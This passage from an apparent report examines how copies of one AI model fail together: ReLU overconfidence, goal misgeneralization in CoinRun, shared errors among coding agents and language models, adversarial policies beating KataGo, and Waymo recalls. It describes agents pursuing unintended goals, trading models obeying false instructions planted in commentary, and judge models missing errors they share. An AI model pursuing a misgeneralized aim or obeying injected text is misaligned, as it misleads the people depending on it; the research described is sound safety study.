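A wrong answer does less damage if the model signals that it is unsure, since the unit can then stop or ask a person. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages. With two possible answers, the confidence in the leading one is

1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is its lead over the other. A lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

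Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common kind, almost always become confident when the input is extreme enough. The units in these networks pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. An input that keeps moving away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that continues forever in that direction. There the scores change at constant rates, so one answer's lead keeps growing and its confidence approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data.

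The proof does not fully apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that limiting the range of inputs also limits the confidence. Hein and colleagues found that a modified training method reduced confidence far from the data with little effect on ordinary accuracy, so the problem is not inherent in every trained network.

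Several networks trained on the same task can agree and still be wrong, so checking whether they agree may not catch misplaced confidence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a small experiment in which this happened. A group of ReLU networks learned a quantity that falls with the square of distance, 1/r², and then had to predict it at distances outside the training range. Their average error was 2.42, but their disagreement with each other was only 9% as large, because they had all continued the curve as a straight line in the same direction.

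In the same experiment, another group of networks had the geometry of the problem built in, so that only distance could affect their answers. This kept them accurate at new angles, with an error of about 0.05, but at new distances their error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary networks.

Confidence also becomes less trustworthy under shift in larger tests on images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a much greater mismatch between confidence and accuracy on two shifted collections than on ImageNet. One of these collections shows ImageNet objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A fallback that starts only when confidence is low may therefore fail to start in the conditions it is meant for. Separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs are one proposed remedy.

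### Goal misgeneralization

The failures described so far are wrong answers about a single input. A system that acts over time can also fail by keeping its abilities in new conditions but pursuing an aim other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguishes it from a loss of ability, as when a robot gets stuck or falls over.

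One experiment used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

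In a replication using *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moves and jumps to the right at random. The difference may simply reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

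Words such as "aim" here describe only behaviour, not what happens inside the network. More than one aim can fit the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's aim was "go right" or "go to the wall". They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

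Small changes to the training data helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing it anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But these are simple games, and the researchers knew which coincidence to remove. A developer of a delivery drone would first have to notice that, say, every customer in the training data lived in a house with a lawn.

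This failure is also the hardest for a fleet's supervisors to see, because a car that drives smoothly to the wrong place may look normal until it gets there, unlike one that stops in the road.

### What the benchmarks of shift found

The experiments above isolate particular mechanisms, while benchmarks measure how much accuracy falls when inputs shift, whatever the cause. ImageNet-C does this with artificial blur, noise and weather, and the table above shows how severe the losses were for a standard network in 2020. ImageNetV2 is a gentler test, with new photographs collected by following the original ImageNet test set's procedure as closely as possible. In 2019, accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the originals. WILDS collects shifts that arise in practice, including satellite images from later years, wildlife photographs from new camera sites and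 tissue slides from a new hospital.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on such tests and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. The relation was strong on variants of ImageNet and on the satellite and wildlife collections from WILDS, and it held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. If it held everywhere, ordinary progress on standard tests would also make models safer when their inputs shift.

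The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions of small images and for the tissue slides, a medical task where buyers should worry about a change of hospital. It is also little help in predicting how models with nearly equal standard scores will differ under shift, as the 50 ResNets show. Two accuracies can rise together while a large gap remains between them, so a better standard score is a reason to expect improvement under shift but does not measure how bad the worst conditions still are.

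### How far scale and broader data have narrowed the gap

Newer models do much better on the old tests. For example, the table shows that ResNet-50 lost 67 points of accuracy at the strongest contrast setting, while the larger BiT lost 40. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models and found that larger training sets improved accuracy under distortion more than advanced designs did.

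The improvement may have occurred because larger models learned more general rules, or because the large datasets already contain the distortions, so that the test no longer involves a shift. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurry, noisy and snowy pictures like those of ImageNet-C in a large collection of web images. They therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, or covering it with image patches like stickers.

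One large network, first trained on about two billion web images, scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs in 16 broad categories. On the new distortions, it scored between 24.6% (stickers) and 88.2% (a checkerboard of light and dark squares). Further training on the same distortions raised its scores to between 67.4% and 97.8%. The distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them, so the network's first scores reflected a failure to use that information. Accuracy also varied widely across the 58 vision models that Li and colleagues tested. The best did very well, which suggests that greater exposure does not fully explain the progress since 2018.

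Training a model to resist one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. In the 2021 comparison of 52 models, those trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image became more vulnerable to random distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, could be more vulnerable to difficult natural images when developers had hardened them against manipulation. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) concludes from recent tests that models linking images with text can still be fragile when their input changes.

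Robots must also act on what they perceive, which adds ways to fail. In *Colosseum V2*, Sukhatme and Singh (2026) tested robot models on 28 simulated tasks and found that performance often fell when conditions changed, despite the models' broad training on images and language. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), earlier benchmarks had shown that a new camera angle, or new starting positions for the robot and objects, usually reduces such models' performance more than new lighting or backgrounds do.

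Robot models are already becoming less sensitive to camera changes. *From Pixels to Actions* (November 2026) reported that a new model scored 94.5 out of 100 when the camera changed and 91.7 when the wording of instructions changed. Its gains were smaller when the layout of the scene or the robot itself changed. Adapting a model to a known change is also becoming easier. The method in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) needs only one human demonstration per task to adapt to a new visual setting, such as a different camera position, but somebody has to notice the change and supply the demonstration first.

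Such clean comparisons are harder to make for cars, since nobody can replay a real street with only the light changed. The recall of Waymo's robotaxis over how they handled closed ramps at least shows that a driving system with extensive road experience can still mishandle a fairly ordinary scene, although the flaw may have been in hand-written rules.

For a fleet, broader data mainly makes shifted days rarer. If it removes nine out of ten of them for the 1,000 units in the previous section, the average failure rate falls from 0.399% to 0.13%, and a shifted day comes about once in three years instead of three or four times a year. Each one still causes about 300 failures. The developer would also need to test the fleet for about 3,000 days, instead of 299, to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

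### People under the same distortions

People also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Drivers crash in fog, and radiologists misread unusual scans. If people fail as often as models do in such conditions, the models' failures there are not a reason to prefer people.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people and three leading networks the same images, distorted in twelve ways. People and networks performed similarly when the researchers altered only the colours, and people did clearly better on everything else. Under heavy noise, one network answered "bottle" to almost every image.

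The researchers also tested whether training on distortions would solve the problem. Networks far outperformed people on whichever distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored only 11% to 14% on that type, even though its training included another type of noise that looks very similar to people. A network trained on the missing type scored more than 70%, and random guessing would score about 6%.

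People were once more accurate than models at recognising objects in altered images, but that advantage has largely disappeared. In the 2021 study, which used 17 sets of altered images and 90 human observers, the best models matched or beat people on most sets. People were at a disadvantage because each image appeared for only a fifth of a second. Li and colleagues gave their 19 participants 2.5 seconds, and the best models still matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. People did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which redraws the picture as bent vertical lines.

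But a fleet's risk also depends on how failures are distributed across conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the human data from the 2021 study and found that people's accuracy varied less across kinds of distortion than that of models, which did very well on some and failed badly on others. A model's accuracy in rain is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in glare, even if its average across all conditions matches a person's.

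Xu and colleagues also compared people with each other. Under mild distortion, different people tended to fail on the same images, often with the same wrong answer. As the distortion became more severe, their errors became more individual. Even at low contrast, though, people still largely agreed on which images they could recognise. The study had only four observers for each condition, and naming a picture in a laboratory is much simpler than driving. Still, the finding suggests that human drivers make somewhat varied errors in the conditions they find hardest, whereas copies of one model vary only through their sensors and positions.

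### What every copy inherits

All four mechanisms affect the weights, which are the same in every copy of a model. A model that has learned to recognise a hospital instead of a disease will apply the same rule when it is installed in a second hospital. The random seed that made one ResNet worse on pixelated images than ResNets trained from other seeds would have the same effect in every car that carried that network. A model computes its confidence along with its answer, so a scene that makes one unit confidently wrong will usually make the others confidently wrong too, and none of them will ask for help. An agent that has learned to go right will do so in every machine that runs it.

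Some units can still avoid the failure because of local differences, such as a better camera angle or a street without the feature that triggers the mistake. But a locked model cannot learn from the first unit's failure, so every copy that meets the same conditions is exposed to the same fault until the developer changes the weights.

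## Experiments on whether models share mistakes

An operator can buy different models instead of running copies of one, to reduce the risk that they all fail together. For example, a city might license robotaxis from three companies in the hope that a street where one company's cars fail will be safe for the others. The theory of hard inputs predicts that different models will still fail together more often than chance, but not how much more often. Researchers have measured this for computer programs and language models, and generally found that using different models helps much less than it would if failures were independent.

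### Programs written separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor, by checking fifteen conditions such as whether a set of radar points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

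Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

The observed number is ten times the expected one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar observed-to-expected ratio for AI systems that check each other's work. A ratio of 1 means the checker misses the builder's mistakes no more often than it misses anyone else's, and a higher ratio means the two share blind spots.

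A first analysis found that each shared mistake occurred at both universities, so none came from a habit at just one of them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

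Supporters of separate versions objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson say in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it tested only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. The original paper warned that separate versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, but it did not call them useless. The experiment had limits, since the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees.

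Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could prove that very reliable systems fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion runs. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30 billion runs without a joint failure to support that figure with 95% confidence.

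Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs. The researchers gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were run on a million more. Twenty-seven of these never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

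The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. In 87 of the matching pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. The main cause was the condition about circles. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the smallest circle is only as wide as the distance between the outer two, while the circle through all three can be much wider. Writing the program in another language does not correct this mistake.

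Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of the 48 programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. But more than half of the 387 comes from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. The other two members of a trio could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average single program failed 173 times. If all 48 had failed independently at their actual rates, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times. Voting corrected mistakes that one program made alone but could not correct the circle mistake when two members of a trio had made it, and the worst trios failed on 419 tests.

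*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on one kind of task, writing programs to solve 224 problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, a majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This gain was 44% of what they calculated it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

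When all five programs came from the same model, the vote captured 24% of the possible gain. Mixing models nearly doubled that share, but it was still less than half. Mixing programming languages helped less, and changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

The results also depended on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in their failures, and votes among five of their programs achieved 69% of the possible gain. With one pair of weak models, voting was worse than using a single program. No combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which reached a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair. An operator may therefore have to choose between the most reliable model and a more varied fleet.

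Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the overlap score they used grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

Counting joint failures can also miss shared faults. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs relied on overall features of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

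### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons among hundreds of models because public leaderboards already hold their answers. One measure takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. Using this measure, Kim and colleagues found that 71 models matched 60% of the time on four-option questions, where random picking would produce a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, they compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

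The random baseline is easy to exceed, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. If two models were both wrong on only one of 10,000 questions and gave the same wrong answer, they would score 100%.

Another measure, *error consistency*, asks whether two models succeed and fail on the same questions more often than their accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. The measure is

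(observed match − expected match)/(1 − expected match).

If the two models' results actually match on 91% of questions, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the error correlation, r.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. A model that is 51% sure of an answer and another that is 49% sure of it therefore count as nearly alike. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that the models would choose the same answer if each drew at random from its own probabilities.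 They then subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone, much as in the formula above.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend appeared in two large collections of questions and in the individual subjects within them. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

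Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to share more mistakes. On the four-option test, their estimates imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for an average pair. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design each added about seven points, slightly more than the five points for higher accuracy. Buying from different companies thus gives some protection, but perhaps less than a buyer would expect.

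These similarities also weaken checks in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

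Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs, in which every employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models is surely justified, because some applicants suit the job better than others, so the 20% figure reflects both shared mistakes and correct rankings.

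### Why test results may mislead

Errors in a test's answer key could make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 four-option questions. When two models both give the true answer to one of those 30, both are marked wrong and they appear to share a mistake. If each model knows 60% of the answers and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, independently of the other model, the two will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each knows 95%, they will match on about 89%, because the key is wrong for most of the questions that both are marked wrong on.

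Goel and colleagues also tested whether question difficulty explains the trend, and found that mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. This makes difficulty an unlikely cause but does not rule out faulty answer keys. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in their programming study, where stronger models failed less like other models. They judged programs by running them and comparing the results with those of human solutions, which makes a wrong key less likely. This fits the answer-key explanation, but the studies also used different models, tasks and measures, so it remains unclear whether models' mistakes become more alike as models improve.

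Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys because events settle them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes a forecasting site had recorded. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

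But some of that correlation comes from the events themselves. Two people who give a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither has made a mistake. The comparison with people may therefore be unfair, depending on how the earlier research measured people's errors. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

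The error correlation between two models depends on the mix of easy and hard inputs, so even a flawless test may give the wrong figure for real use. If two models never fail on easy inputs and independently fail on half of the hard ones, their error correlation is zero on a test of only hard inputs, but about 0.5 in a city where 1% of inputs are hard. Benchmarks tend to contain many hard questions because easy ones don't distinguish good models from each other, so they could understate how much failures overlap in ordinary use. To estimate the risk to a fleet, an operator would need to know which inputs cause several models to fail and how often those inputs occur.

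### Trading agents from different companies

Ross and colleagues asked in their simulated-market study whether models behave more alike because they are capable or because they come from the same company. Their 64 trading scenarios varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between price and true value. For each of the 21 pairs among the seven models, they measured how strongly the two models' trades correlated after removing the part that this gap explained.

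The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, whether the researchers measured capability by a general knowledge test or by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots. Capability and company together explained 48% to 58% of the differences between pairs, but sharing a company had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that two capable models from different companies behave more alike than two weak models from the same company. If that is right, buying the best model from each of several companies may give a fleet less variety than a buyer would expect.

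The evidence is weak because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and only a few pairs shared a company. The remaining part of a trade is also not necessarily a mistake. A trader can have good reasons to respond to recent prices or analysts' opinions, and two models that understand a scenario well should respond to it similarly.

The study's experiment with misleading commentary produced clearer mistakes, but each simulated market contained copies of only one language model, alongside the random traders. The commentary falsely claimed that the asset's displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% to 68% did when it was false, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest capability scores of the three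 models and the worst result. Because the commentary included instructions, the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in text they read. It also shows that the same false commentary could mislead models from two companies.

### A weakness found on purpose

Experiments that sample inputs and count failures can easily miss a rare weakness. An attacker searches for failures instead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for failures in KataGo, which is the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and plays far better than any person.

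The researchers trained an opposing program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to end games too early, and a simple hand-written rule stopped that attack completely. The researchers then trained another opponent against the repaired program and found a deeper weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of some large groups of its own stones when they form a ring, and can lose a whole group at once. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the stones.

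This opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. It still won 72% when KataGo made ten million visits. Yet the opponent was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Other programs shared the weakness, although the trained opponent rarely beat them. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs from other teams, because it had learned to predict KataGo's moves and these programs moved differently. People adapted the strategy more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program run by someone else on a public server.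 The researcher also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the strategy against programs including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. When an attack on one model fails against another, the second model may therefore still have the same weakness.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the weakness. The original opponent then almost stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one defence, they alternately improved the defender and the attacker over nine rounds of training. The table gives the win rates of opponents trained against these versions.

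| Version of KataGo | Search visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, some training on the weakness | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more still | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

After the nine rounds, the defended program nearly always beat the attackers it had already met. But when Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent without using the attackers from those rounds, the new opponent won 81% of games at a lower search setting of 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The new opponent exploited another variation of the same weakness, one that a person would have found no harder to defend against than the earlier variations.

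The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program to professional strength, but attacks of the same kind beat it too, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. The researchers suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program trains against itself and so meets only opponents that play as it does. If so, an operator who buys two models with different designs may still get the same blind spot in both if they were trained the same way.

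The defences made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it searched more, but none of them removed the weakness. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions would do.

An attack also shows little about how often a weakness matters in ordinary use. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A fleet with a similar flaw might run for years without trouble if nobody looked for it. But an attacker who obtained a single unit, for example by capturing a drone, could practise against it in private and then use the same trick on every other copy.

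## Recall records and incidents in robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis are the best-documented fleets that share a learned driver. They drive on public roads, where police, passengers and passers-by can record what happens, and US law requires companies to report vehicle safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The fleets run into their weaknesses by chance, not through a deliberate search like the one that produced the programs that beat KataGo. Most of the records concern Waymo, which owns its cars and runs closely related versions of one driving system in all of them.

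### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and sat at an angle, straddling a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

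Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the system wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. A driving system must predict where each nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Nearly all vehicles travel the way they face, so a model could learn to rely on that and be right for millions of miles. This would be a shortcut like the ones in the laboratory experiments, although Waymo doesn't describe how its system made the prediction.

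The second car had its own sensors and saw the pickup from a slightly different position, but the difference was too small to prevent the same error. Two human drivers might also have misjudged such an unusual sight, and nobody has published how many other Waymo cars passed the truck safely that day. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days later, which is quick for a vehicle repair but far too slow to prevent a second failure that follows the first within minutes.

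### A flaw in every car

Waymo has since filed recall reports on several other flaws. Each report gives the number of vehicles recalled and the estimated percentage that have the defect. A carmaker that had received some badly welded axles might estimate that 2% of its recalled cars had one. Waymo enters 100%, because every recalled car ran the flawed software. The share of cars that misbehaved appears to have been far smaller.

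| Flaw | Cars with the flaw | Events listed in the report | Time from first listed event to repair of the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 police citations and one other event | 56 days |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | No final repair when Waymo filed the report |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | 79 days |

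The number of cars that can share one flaw has grown quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars that ran Waymo software older than a November 2024 release, and it again lists 100% of them as defective. Two years after that release, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars.

Waymo's update of 20 August 2025, which changed how its system predicts what other road users intend to do, introduced the school-bus flaw. Waymo had installed the update widely by mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an updated car would stop correctly for a school bus, then wrongly determine that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

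The feature was old, but the predictions it depended on had changed, much as a scanner update changed the images that reached the mammography model. In Waymo's case, the part that changed and the part that misbehaved were in the same car. A developer who tests for new streets and weather can therefore miss a shift caused by their own update.

These failures were spread over several weeks. The first known event was on 22 September, and the 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November. Each one could have looked like a single driver's mistake. Waymo's engineers found the common cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which the cars passed school buses. None of the events led to a collision. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the report doesn't include the figures.

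The flood recall is based on a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a stretch too flooded to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The perception system had worked, at least in part, so the error was mainly in the decision to keep driving.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the cars' *operating limits*, the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which a system is approved. It used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. On 11 May, NHTSA noted that the company had still not supplied a final remedy. Later that month, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded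 areas. The first restrictions had evidently not been enough. The suspension also shows that a shared flaw can interrupt service in several cities at once, even when nobody gets hurt.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

The freeway recall is the most useful for studying joint failure because its report gives the dates of the events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

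From 11 April to 18 May is 38 days. Suppose that cars made this mistake independently and at a constant rate, so that each of the 13 events was equally likely to fall on any of those days. The chance that seven particular events all fall on one particular day is (1/38)^7. There are 1,716 ways to pick seven events out of 13, and 38 days on which they could coincide, so the chance that any day has seven or more is at most

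38 × 1,716 × (1/38)^7,

or about one in 1.8 million. The chance that all 13 events fall on no more than three days is about one in 26 billion.

The variance of the daily number of events was about 5.4 times what it would have been with independent failures. Under the variance formula, an error correlation of only about 0.001 is enough to produce that in a fleet of 3,871 cars.

These calculations rule out a constant, independent rate, but they don't establish that copying the software caused the clusters. The cars that failed on the same day had probably met the same closures, and a badly marked closure would produce a cluster of mistakes among human drivers too. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many Waymo cars reached the closures and handled them correctly, and how many people drove in by mistake. Seven failures in seven encounters would mean that the software reliably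 failed there, whereas seven in 700 would mean that it usually handled the closures correctly and that the cluster came mostly from heavy traffic past one difficult spot.

Waymo also restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had made some operational changes, so the cars had fewer chances to fail between the clusters. The report doesn't give the length of these restrictions. The most extreme assumption is that cars drove on freeways only from 11 to 19 April and on 18 May, which is ten days. The chance that all 13 events would fall on three days or fewer then rises from one in 26 billion to about one in 53,000, which is still hard to attribute to luck.

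A third and potentially more serious problem is that the 13 events may not be a full list, because Waymo refers to "these and other events" in describing its decision in May. If another 100 events had been scattered evenly over the 38 days, the fleet would have averaged about three a day, and a day with seven would be expected about once in the period. The cluster would then be unremarkable unless the seven also shared a location. To settle the matter, Waymo would have to publish every event and the number of closures its cars encountered.

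The clusters may not come from a single flaw. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. Waymo says the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The recognition failure sounds like an error in a learned model, but the priority error could come from a learned model or from priorities that engineers set by hand.

### How fast and how well Waymo repaired its cars

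Waymo began installing its construction-zone software fix on 16 June 2026, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. This speed is the best argument for a uniform fleet in these records, because no taxi company could change the habits of thousands of human drivers in two weeks.

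Designing a repair takes longer than installing it. The construction-zone repair reached the last car 79 days after the first listed event, and installation took only the last 13 of those days. For the towed truck, the whole process took 32 days. Updates can also introduce flaws, as the school-bus case shows. Waymo's first known school-bus event came within about a week of the new release being widely installed. Installing updates in stages reduces this risk if the first cars updated encounter the conditions that expose the update's faults. Cars updated in August, for example, might encounter few school buses before term starts.

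The construction-zone repair also didn't last. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars over another problem with closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recall filing lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. A few days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

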